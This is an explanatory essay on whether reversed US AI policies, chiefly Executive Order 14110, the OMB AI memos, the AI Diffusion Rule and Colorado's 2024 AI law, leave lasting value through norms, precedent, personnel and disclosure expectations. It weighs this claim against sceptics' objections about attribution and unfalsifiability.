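# Whether Reversed AI Policies Leave Lasting Value Through Norms, Precedent and Personnel

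## Reversed AI policies and what can outlast them

Some government policies on artificial intelligence have not lasted. The best-known example is *Executive Order 14110*, a long directive to federal agencies on making AI safe and trustworthy, which US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Many people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI counted it as a victory. President Donald Trump revoked it a little under fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

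People disagree about whether a reversed AI policy leaves anything of value behind. Advocates say that such a policy remains useful after its repeal because it widens the range of policies politicians will consider, provides text for later rules, trains officials and leads people to expect openness from AI companies. Sceptics reply that nobody can measure these effects and that supporters are too quick to credit them. The answer affects how much effort to put into a policy that the next government may well undo.

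A *reversal* here means the repeal, revocation, withdrawal or replacement of a policy that a government had adopted. What a reversal ends depends a good deal on what the policy did and on its legal form, so it helps to examine the parts of the 2023 order first.

### What the 2023 order required

In a one-year review by the Washington think tank Brookings (2024), Cameron Kerry put the order at 110 pages and called it the longest in history. Most of it gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines.

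The part that affected private companies most directly was a reporting duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well, or easily could, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers had to keep the government informed of what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the parameters themselves, which are needed to run a copy) and how they guarded against theft. They also had to share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws.

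The order left the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters counted, but set interim thresholds that applied until the department did so. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if it had fast internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, to train a model exactly at the main threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer. Companies had to report but did not have to ask permission, and nothing in this part of the order let the government stop a release.

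A president cannot impose duties on private firms without legal authority. The order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to have Commerce propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. That act allows controls on foreign dealings during a declared emergency.

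The rest of the order assigned work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and red-teaming AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency management, had to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, apply minimum safeguards wherever its use of AI affected people's rights or safety, and report publicly on its compliance. The order also launched a hiring drive, which it called a "national surge in AI talent", with a task force, faster hiring routes and training for existing staff. The order stated that it created no right enforceable in court against the government, so outsiders could not sue to make agencies comply.

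### What the revocation did and did not cancel

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a single line, item (ggg) of *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It appears between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. A follow-up, *Executive Order 14236* (2025), states that the earlier order rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda.

The line removed the president's standing instructions to collect reports from developers, finish the remaining tasks, and maintain the White House AI Council that the order had created. It left the two statutes in place, because a president cannot repeal a statute. It also did not end the emergency behind the cloud provisions, which dates from 2015 and concerns malicious cyber activity. President Trump noted in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House that this emergency remained in effect.

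Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the repeal of the 2023 order did not by itself undo what agencies had already done under it. That required a separate process, which began three days later with a second Trump order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order directs senior White House officials to review all agency actions taken under the 2023 order and identify any that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The Office of Management and Budget got 60 days to revise its two memos on AI. Some Biden policies were not on the first-day list of revocations. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, reports that two orders from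 January 2025, on AI infrastructure and on cybersecurity, were still intact two days after the revocation.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after the second order, concluded that the repeal "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed the 2023 order's tasks. That seems right for the tasks with deadlines, but it is less convincing for the reporting duty, which was continuous and so could never be complete. The evidence of completion also came largely from the Biden administration, whose own report card listed all 150 requirements due in the first year as finished, as Courtney Radsch noted in the Brookings review. Agencies could also meet a requirement without doing it thoroughly. Sorelle Friedler recalled in the same review that the Justice Department's 2023 inventory of its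 AI uses (required since before the order) listed only four. None was facial recognition, although government auditors had found the department using it extensively.

### How orders, memos, regulations and statutes end

An executive order is the easiest of these to reverse, since a new president need only sign another. The Congressional Research Service gives an example in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Each time the presidency changed parties after that, the new president revoked his predecessor's order within weeks: Bill Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001, and Barack Obama in January 2009.

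Agency guidance takes slightly longer to reverse, mainly because someone has to write the replacement. An agency can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). The main memo on federal use of AI, M-24-10, stayed in effect for 73 days after the order that had called for it was revoked. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, which "rescinds and replaces" it.

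A final regulation is harder to reverse. The law treats repealing a rule as making one, so the agency generally has to publish a proposal, take and consider comments, and publish a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. There are exceptions, such as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the agency collects comments. The AI Diffusion Rule shows how long ending a rule can take. The Commerce Department issued it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days earlier, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced in *Department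 of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule, and told its staff not to enforce it.

The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the administration had withdrawn a planned replacement, and a former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, finally removed the old text from the regulations when it took effect on 19 November 2026. The Diffusion Rule therefore has two end dates. May 2025 is the more useful one for judging what the rule left behind, because from then on companies knew that nobody would enforce it.

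The Congressional Review Act gives Congress and the president a faster way to strike down a recent final rule, by joint resolution. The law then treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". An agency that rushes out a rule late in a presidency may therefore leave its future leaders less room to regulate than if it had issued no rule.

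Statutes usually last longest because only a legislature can repeal them, though a court can block them or strike them down. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, and lawmakers spent the next two years trying to revise it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement in April 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) states that the new act "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions with new requirements. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (Constangy, 2026) describes the new act as much narrower, with a focus on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The 2024 law's duties never took effect, because they were not due to begin until 30 June 2026.

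The Biden administration tried to move the 2023 order's reporting duty into a regulation, which would have been harder to reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed the regulation in September 2024. But a new administration can halt an unfinished rule on its first day, so a proposal gives a policy almost no protection.

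### Survival, finished work and lasting effects

People who say a reversed policy "lives on" may mean different things, some of which are not evidence for the advocates' claim.

Sometimes all or part of a policy that seems to have been reversed remains in effect. M-24-10 still applied to federal agencies between 20 January and 3 April 2025. If they followed it during those 73 days, they did so because the directive was still in force, which does not show that habits or norms outlive directives. This holds whether the order and its memos count as a single policy, only partly reversed until April, or as separate policies with separate end dates.

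Sometimes a policy had its effect before it was repealed. The order required the Treasury to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity risks in finance, and it did. Whatever good the report did in 2024 counts among the order's ordinary benefits, even if everyone had forgotten the report by the following January.

A *lasting effect* is a consequence that continues after a policy is reversed and would not exist without the policy. The Treasury report qualifies only if banks or regulators still used it after January 2025 and nobody would have written something similar anyway. The second condition requires a judgement about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the policy had never been adopted. This judgement is easy to get wrong. Federal agencies' inventories of their AI uses can be mistaken for a legacy of the 2023 order, which called for them every year. President Trump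 had already required inventories in December 2020, and the 2023 order itself cites an act of Congress as the basis for them. Brookings made a similar mistake when it listed the first version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, among the achievements of the order's first year. The order names that framework as a step the administration had already taken.

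The right way to measure a reversed policy's lasting value is to compare a world in which a government adopted the policy and then reversed it with one in which it never adopted the policy. Comparing the present with a world in which the policy had stayed in force measures the loss from the reversal instead.

*Residual value* is the total worth of a reversed policy's lasting effects, and it can be negative. The bar on "substantially the same" rules can have that effect, and so can later policymakers' efforts to distance themselves from the old policy. In March 2026, while new chip rules were under debate, the Commerce Department promised that they would not resemble the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People familiar with the draft told Freifeld that it looked quite burdensome too, so the promise may have been mostly rhetoric. But if it did rule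 out useful options, that loss counts against the Biden framework's residual value.

### Four proposed channels

In a review before the repeal, Brookings suggested that the order's tenets "may outlive any possible repeal" because so much of the work was going on inside agencies. Nicol Turner Lee, in the same review, was less sure and wanted Congress to write the order's main elements into law. Advocates have since proposed four ways a policy's value might outlast its reversal.

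The *Overton window* is the range of proposals that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. A policy may widen it by showing that the government can carry out an idea without disaster, so that the idea stops sounding radical even to the party that repealed the policy. The most obvious possible example is the June 2026 order on government testing of new models, which came from the same president who had revoked the 2023 order. The earlier order may not have influenced the later one, though, since a politician can come to an old idea for different reasons.

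*Templates and precedent* leave more written evidence. A template is wording, a threshold or a procedure from one policy that a later policy reuses. The 2023 order called for a chief AI officer at every agency, and so does M-25-21, the Trump administration's replacement memo, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A later policy can also alter a template. Commerce's proposed reporting regulation in 2024 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). That reuse came before the revocation, so it illustrates copying but is not itself a lasting effect. A precedent is an earlier official act that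 makes a similar later act easier to justify. For example, a later president who wanted safety-test results from AI companies could cite the earlier use of the Defense Production Act to demand them, even without reusing any of its wording.

*Personnel* are the people a policy hires or trains, who keep their skills and contacts when it ends. The usual example is the staff of the Commerce Department body founded as the AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name twice. They worked with developers to test advanced models before release. Someone who learned that work in 2024 still knew how to do it in February 2025, whether or not they still worked for the government. This counts as lasting value only if the person later uses the skill to do something useful that nobody else would have done as well.

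The last channel is *expectations of transparency*. Once companies are used to disclosing something, customers, journalists and investors may take silence as a bad sign, so the companies may keep disclosing it without any legal duty. For example, a developer might keep publishing red-team results for its frontier models (those among the most capable when released) after January 2025 because it fears the questions that stopping would raise. But the order's reports went to the government, not to the public, and the order mentions voluntary commitments that American companies had already made, so some of the pressure for openness existed before it.

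### AI policies reversed so far

The table gives the main American reversals up to early December 2026.

| Policy | Adopted | Reversed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | President Trump revoked it |
| M-24-10, memo on federal use of AI | March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | The budget office replaced it |
| M-24-18, memo on federal purchases of AI | October 2024 | 3 April 2025 | The budget office replaced it |
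| AI Diffusion Rule on chip and model exports | 15 January 2025 | Announced 13 May 2025; formal 19 November 2026 | Commerce rescinded it, having never enforced it |
| Colorado Senate Bill 24-205 | 2024 | 14 May 2026 | The legislature replaced it with a narrower law |

The list excludes vetoed bills such as California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It never became law, so there was nothing to reverse. The list does include the Colorado law and the Diffusion Rule, although companies never had to carry out the duties in either. A legislature had enacted the law and an agency had issued the rule, companies had compliance dates to prepare for, and it took a further official act to repeal or rescind each. A vetoed bill can also influence later law, but counting that influence here would make the record of reversed policies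 look better than it is.

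## The case that reversed policies leave lasting value

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the civil liberties nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, thought President Trump had little left to undo when he revoked the 2023 order. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. She said anyone could build on the agencies' reports, and that the reports were already helping companies, federal agencies and state governments.

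Lasting value, though, depends more on who kept using the reports after January 2025 than on whether agencies had finished them. Givens also said that the order built on themes that the first Trump administration had raised and members of both parties in Congress had repeated. That may explain how parts of the order could survive a change of president, but it also makes it harder to credit the order with any lasting effect, since agencies might have taken up the same themes without it.

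Others had praised the order a few months earlier for what people learned from it. Yacine Jernite leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. He told Andrews, in *The White House AI executive order*, that later debates would be "much better informed from having tried to grapple with AI in those specific settings". He was referring to work such as a Commerce Department report on models whose weights anyone can download, which he thought could serve as groundwork for rules on particular uses of AI. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group, thought the order's most significant result was that the whole federal government had examined AI at the same time, whereas agencies usually look only at the part that concerns them.

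Kirk Nahra, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Andrews that the standards the government sets for itself start to define the field. He advised his clients to expect those standards to reach private companies through regulation within a couple of years.

All three spoke before the November 2024 election, so they were not predicting what would survive a repeal. Jernite's and Cooper's reasoning still applies fairly well, because a president cannot revoke what people have learned. Nahra's applies less well, because his clients had reason to prepare early only while they expected regulation to follow, and the revocation gave them grounds to stop expecting it.

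### Policy windows

Knowledge from an old policy is useful only if someone gets a chance to apply it. The best-known account of how such chances arise is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He based it on interviews with more than 240 people involved in federal policymaking, mostly on health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*.

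Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams", which *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) calls the problem, policy and politics streams. The problem stream contains the conditions people think the government should address. The policy stream contains the solutions specialists are working on, and the politics stream contains elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood. The streams mostly run separately. When a problem has people's attention, a workable solution exists and politicians are willing to act, a *policy window* opens and a large change becomes possible for a while.

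Developing a solution is usually the slowest part of policymaking. Kingdon describes a "softening up" in which specialists float ideas, draft proposals, revise them after criticism and float them again, often for years (in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*). Attention shifts much faster, and Cairney (2017) points out in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that by the time policymakers turn to a problem, it is too late to start designing an answer. Successful advocates therefore prepare early and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Even so, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone can use them.

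People in AI policy have their own version of this argument. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 essay, draws on the economist's claim that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Its examples include the Patriot Act, which Congress passed the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the 2008 bank rescue, which it passed about three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The essay advises people who want radical AI policy to publish their predictions, prepare proposals and wait for a crisis that fits the predictions. One reader objected that the second Trump administration was making many once-unthinkable changes without a crisis. Another warned that officials in a crisis should expect many sets of proposals, from groups that vary widely in honesty.

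A proposal can be kept ready for a policy window even if no government has ever adopted it, so the windows argument does not by itself show that adoption adds anything. Advocates must also argue that a policy is easier to pick up again once a government has tried it. Government lawyers have already found a legal basis for it, officials have settled the definitions, and there may be some evidence on whether it works. That evidence could matter a good deal, since Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the danger of a window closing before good solutions have enough evidence behind them.

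How much lasting value a reversed policy leaves depends on how far its implementation got. The 2023 order's reporting duty applied to developers for only about a year, because the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose it. The exchanges were confidential, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how they worked in practice, so most of the experience stayed with the officials and companies that took part. The AI Diffusion Rule left a detailed text but almost no experience, because nobody enforced it. A new political opportunity may have revived an old policy in June 2026, when President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

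### How norms spread

Some advocates hope that a practice will become normal, so that nobody needs a crisis or a new rule to keep it going. Scholars of international relations describe norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, as having a life cycle in three stages. In the first stage, campaigners try to persuade governments one at a time. If enough agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which other governments adopt it largely because their peers have. They want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

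Women's suffrage is the standard example. The first stage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to about 1930. By then twenty countries, roughly a third of those that existed, had given women the vote, all of them under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure.

Official rules can strengthen a norm by specifying what it requires and what counts as breaking it. Before the 2023 order, a company that promised to test its models for dangerous abilities could decide which models it meant. The order set a threshold and listed what companies had to report. A norm can also survive losing one powerful government's support. The United States at first supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines and then refused to join the treaty, but the norm spread anyway.

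Whether this helps the case for the 2023 order depends on how far the norm of safety testing and disclosure had spread by January 2025. If the norm had passed the tipping point, pressure from other companies and governments could have replaced the legal duty. If campaigners were still persuading companies one at a time, the revocation took away one of their best arguments. The theory includes no way to identify a tipping point in advance, so it cannot settle which of these was true. The one-third figure also comes from studies of countries, and a handful of companies competing for customers may behave quite differently.

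### What people learn from a law

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, Richard McAdams, a law professor there, thinks laws change behaviour by giving people information and helping them coordinate, apart from any threat of punishment or respect for authority.

People learn from a ban on smoking in restaurants that lawmakers think smoke is dangerous and that many of their neighbours disapprove of smoking, and some of them smoke less in public even where nobody enforces the ban. Similarly, a company's directors could learn from the 2023 order that officials took the risk of AI-assisted weapons seriously, and that customers or investors might come to do so too.

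People also learn from a repeal, which is a difficulty for advocates. If directors took the order as evidence that a danger was real, they had little reason to change their minds when it was revoked, since the revocation came with no new finding about the danger. But they would have learned from the revocation that Washington now wanted something else if they had read the order as a sign of what it wanted from them. So the theory better supports the claim that beliefs about risk last than the claim that a sense of obligation does.

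People may also have drawn different lessons from the order. Nadler (2017), replying to McAdams, argues that law influences people mainly through the values and norms of the groups they belong to. Trump's campaign platform had described the order as imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development, and a voter who trusted the platform might well have become more suspicious of safety testing because Biden had required it. Nadler also discusses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who holds that law changes behaviour almost only where it can coerce. If he is right, we should expect companies to drop a costly practice soon after the law stops requiring it.

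Coordination gives advocates a stronger argument. Drivers who have learned to follow a yield sign may keep doing so after it falls down, because each knows what the other will do. A temporary disclosure law could have a permanent effect in a similar way. Suppose six companies each decide whether to publish their safety tests. Publishing costs a company 3 units. Staying silent costs it 1 unit for every rival that publishes, because customers wonder what it is hiding. If nobody publishes, silence costs nothing and no company has a reason to start. If a law makes all six publish and a later government repeals it, a company that stopped would save 3 units but lose 5, one for each rival still publishing. All six therefore keep publishing.

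The result depends on the numbers. If publishing cost 6 units, every company would stop as soon as the law allowed. If all six had already been publishing because of an earlier voluntary agreement, the law would have changed nothing. This second possibility weakens the case that the 2023 order had a lasting effect, because companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made public commitments to the Biden administration in which they welcomed outside oversight.

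### Skills that officials keep

Officials who run a new programme do work that nobody in government has done before, and they learn it partly by making mistakes. After the programme ends, a later government that wants something similar can hire or consult those officials.

Officials can also change what a government wants. During the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists, which helped their views prevail. Supporters of AI testing might hope that the people who built the government's first testing teams will have a similar influence.

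The testing institute may offer evidence of lasting value, but that evidence is hard to interpret because the institute was still operating after the revocation. The work its staff did there in February 2025 shows that an institution survived, not that a skill outlasted its programme. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the June 2026 order might build on testing that began under Biden, and pointed to the technical expertise concentrated at the institute. If so, the staff may have mattered a great deal, but whoever kept the institute open deserves part of the credit.

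### Small steps and radical proposals

Advocates disagree about which policies are worth pursuing. Some want to widen the Overton window by proposing something radical, such as a halt to the development of the most powerful models, so that licensing or testing sounds moderate by comparison. Others prefer to win small measures and build on them. They think of policy as a ratchet, where each measure a government adopts makes the remaining step to the ideal policy smaller and so easier to ask for.

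Supporters of the 2023 order's reporting duty defended it with the ratchet argument. A government office would have the job and the legal authority to collect information about frontier models, and a later government could expand both rather than create them. Officials would get used to handling the information, and in time it would seem natural for the government to have it.

Unlike a radical proposal, which can have influence without any government adopting it, a small measure has to be adopted to work, so a reversal can undo it. Much of the appeal of a small measure was that it would be hard to reverse. But the reporting duty was easy to reverse, and the revocation removed the part that a later government was supposed to expand. It could still leave behind the officials' experience, the precedent for using the Defense Production Act and perhaps the feeling that such reporting was normal.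 The ratchet argument for the order now has to rest on these, which are much weaker than an office with a legal mandate.

Critics of the radical approach say that busy policymakers judge ideas by whether the people behind them seem credible, so an extreme proposal can discredit more moderate ones. In a 2023 magazine article, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. People in Washington have since cited the idea both as making milder proposals look reasonable and as a reason to ignore people who worry about AI.

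Defenders of radical proposals reply that Congress now passes few bills and that those tend to be big, so a modest request may have no better chance than an ambitious one. Some also report that when they ask policymakers what annoys them in meetings, they hear about rude or badly prepared visitors, never about ideas that are too radical. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* takes a similar view, arguing that officials are happy to hear strange ideas and lose patience only with people who do not seem to know how much they are asking for. But small measures can also pass as part of a large bill, so this reply is a weaker objection to the ratchet than it may seem.

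Both sides have little systematic evidence and rely on personal experience and chosen examples. They disagree partly about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within three years may see no point in small steps that need ten years to add up, and will care even less about what a repealed policy leaves behind.

### Quiet work inside governments

Much of the work on AI policy happens in private, in memos to a minister's adviser or comments on a draft international framework. People who do this work think AI safety groups undervalue it because it produces no headlines. In their experience, an adviser who helps an official with whatever they are working on builds trust and can raise harder subjects later.

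Advisers rely heavily on precedent. An official takes less political risk in using a phrase that already appears in another government's document, so advisers look for such phrases and pass them on. Staff at a French AI safety group say they used their work on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 project, to add a question about protecting whistleblowers to the list that companies answer. Wording like this can be copied from one document to another with little public record. An official in Paris could still borrow from an American order after it was revoked, even if an official in Washington would rather not mention it.

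Quiet work has weaknesses that its practitioners partly admit. An election can end an adviser's access. Advisers who measure success by how often official documents use their wording will favour wording that officials already accept, which does nothing to widen the Overton window. Public pressure may also have helped advisers gain access in the first place. Because outsiders cannot see the work, they cannot correct its mistakes or verify advisers' claims of success. A lack of public evidence therefore does not prove that quiet work failed, but it is no reason to think the work succeeded.

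### What the view predicts

Mucciaroni observes that Kingdon's model as a whole cannot be falsified. Whenever a policy passes, someone can say afterwards that the streams met. The claim that reversed policies leave lasting value has the same problem unless its supporters make specific predictions, and the mechanisms above allow some.

If adopting a policy prepares a government to act again, governments that reversed a policy should bring back similar rules faster than governments that never had one adopt comparable rules. The return of a rule is weak evidence by itself, because a serious enough scare could produce the same rule from scratch. The prediction fails if officials have to rebuild the legal basis and procedures anyway, or if governments with no earlier policy respond to the same events just as quickly.

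If reversed policies leave lasting value, later drafters should also copy their text. The strongest evidence would be copied details that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, such as an unusual definition or an arbitrary number. General ideas like "test models before release" are too obvious to count for much. It would weaken the advocates' case if drafters started afresh or took their wording from elsewhere, such as a company's own safety policy.

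If reversed policies leave lasting value through personnel, the people who ran the old programmes should later hold posts where they use what they learned. This prediction fails if most of them leave the field, or if new programmes recruit elsewhere and do equally well. Finding them in relevant jobs is not enough to show that the earlier programme helped, since a talented engineer might have reached the same job without it.

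Finally, if reversed policies leave lasting value, companies should keep disclosing safety information when no law requires it. The best test would be a company that began a burdensome kind of disclosure because of the policy and continued it after the reversal, with no new legal duty and no government contract at stake. The prediction would fail if companies cut back once the duty ended, or if they published only what they had published before the policy.

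## The case that lasting effects are overcredited

Sceptics can accept that reversed policies sometimes have lasting effects, but they argue that supporters claim far more than they can show. It is hard to trace a later policy back to a single earlier one, the claim of lasting influence seems to fit any outcome, and the people who make it often have a stake in it. Some sceptics also argue that an early win can harm a cause for years after the policy is reversed.

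### Many causes for one policy

President Trump's June 2026 order on model testing had many possible causes besides the order he had revoked, so the sequence by itself is very little evidence that the first led to the second. One possible cause is that models had become much more capable. That spring Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for fear that people would use it to exploit weaknesses in software, as the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan noted in *Have we already lost?* (2026).

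In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt compare two American campaigns to show why it is hard to tell what advocacy achieved. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, publicity and coalition-building, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law, which would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, also campaigned for more than a decade. They united well-funded environmental groups behind one plan and won over large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, someone who studied only the health campaign would learn the wrong lessons. They add that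 no single organisation ever wins such a campaign, although several usually claim to have been decisive.

In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where advocates load a bullet and someone spins the cylinder every day. Advocates' preparation is needed to make use of an opportunity, but chance decides when one arises. On this view, the 2023 order could at most have prepared for a later opportunity.

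Shortly after Biden signed the 2023 order on AI, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that progress in language models had prompted it more than any special push by safety advocates had. He expected governments to regulate AI by default, as they had regulated many earlier technologies. If he was right, similar rules would have arrived somewhat later without the order, and its main legacy could be only that it brought them forward.

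China's experience partly supports Barnett. Worries about AI catastrophe had less influence there, yet the government began regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Its approach to generative AI included red-teaming, which suggests that governments can arrive at such testing independently.

Supporters of the 2023 order can answer that progress in AI explains why governments acted but not what they chose to do. Without people who worried about catastrophe, the order might have looked more like the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document that dealt mainly with issues such as discrimination and privacy. A later government might also act because of a new scare and still borrow its methods from a predecessor's policy. Finding out whether it did requires process tracing, which means examining what the later policy contains and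 how officials arrived at it, step by step.

Teles and Schmitt also offer a sceptic only partial support, because they think indirect effects are common. They say success on one issue can set a precedent that helps with another, and even failed campaigns can bring gains. Campaigners never got the Equal Rights Amendment into the US Constitution, but they won much of what they wanted through the courts. State welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s emboldened politicians to try more ambitious changes nationally. One group's work also often benefits other groups. When causes are this hard to trace, some advocates will claim too much credit and others will get none for work that mattered.

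### A claim that fits every outcome

If Congress passes a law on AI testing, supporters of the 2023 order can say that the order prepared the way. If Congress does nothing, they can say that the order's influence is still building, or that things would be worse without it. If they would credit the order in both cases, neither outcome is evidence that it had a lasting effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supporter thinks there is a 50% chance that the 2023 order left a substantial lasting effect. She puts the probability of a new testing order by the end of 2026 at 60% if there was such an effect and 50% if there was not, since a scare could produce one anyway. When the new order arrives, her confidence should rise from 50% to about 55% (0.30 / 0.55) under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. If no order had arrived, it should have fallen to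 about 44% (0.20 / 0.45). She cannot fairly accept the rise unless she would also have accepted the fall. The rise is small because she thought a new order was nearly as likely without any lasting effect.

A long time horizon makes it harder to test whether a reversed policy had lasting effects. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge advocacy over the longest period they can, and cite research on the women's movement to show that a cause can lie dormant for decades before it revives. That is sensible advice for a funder deciding whether to keep paying for work that has not yet shown results, but it also gives supporters of any reversed policy a reason to keep waiting for evidence of its value.

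Specific predictions solve this only if they come with deadlines. An evaluator who replied to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review said that she and her colleagues do something similar. They help clients spell out how they think change will happen, and later check which assumptions were wrong. A supporter of the 2023 order could have done the same in January 2025.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If no similar rule returns, they can say the old policy left nothing, and if one does, they can say it was coming anyway. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), Shakeel Hashim summarised his argument that Trump's order was inevitable because opposition to all regulation was always doomed. Trump had already signed the order by then, so nothing could prove the prediction wrong. Barnett made a forecast that could be proved wrong. He gave a 60% to 90% chance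 that the United States would adopt, before 2035, rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models, and he wrote a question on a forecasting site to settle the matter.

### Who reports the results

Much of what people say about a policy's achievements comes from those who worked for it or funded it. Teles and Schmitt write that "all advocates have profound incentives to overstate their own importance." Asking other advocates does not solve this, because rivals for the same money may judge too harshly and friends too kindly. Funders also want to see success. Schmitt told Firetail that much evaluation is "just self-justification", and Teles complained about measures such as report downloads and retweets, which can reflect activity without influence.

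A reversal probably strengthens the temptation to overstate a policy's lasting effects. A group that spent two years helping to create the policy can no longer tell its donors that the policy is in force, but it can say that the policy changed the debate, which is much harder to check.

People also tend to remember the cases that turned out well. Teles and Schmitt count a prominent failure in the early 1990s among the efforts that led to health reform in 2010. They may be right, but if the 2010 bill had failed too, people might now remember the earlier attempt as the first of two defeats. Most successful laws have some forerunner, so anyone who works backwards from successes will usually find an earlier policy that seems to have contributed. A fairer method is to start with a list of reversed policies and trace what followed each one, including the forgotten ones.

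Official reports can also overstate what was done. The Biden administration counted every first-year requirement of the 2023 order as finished. When the order was new, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Takeaways* warned that agencies had verifiably carried out less than 40% of the actions that earlier orders required. The two figures do not contradict each other, because agencies may have worked harder on the 2023 order or left earlier work undocumented.

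There is little evidence that AI advocates routinely overcredit reversed policies. Teles and Schmitt draw on long experience of American advocacy in general, and they do not measure how often advocates inflate their claims. A proper test would compare independent researchers' findings with the effects claimed in published evaluations of AI funders and the groups they support.

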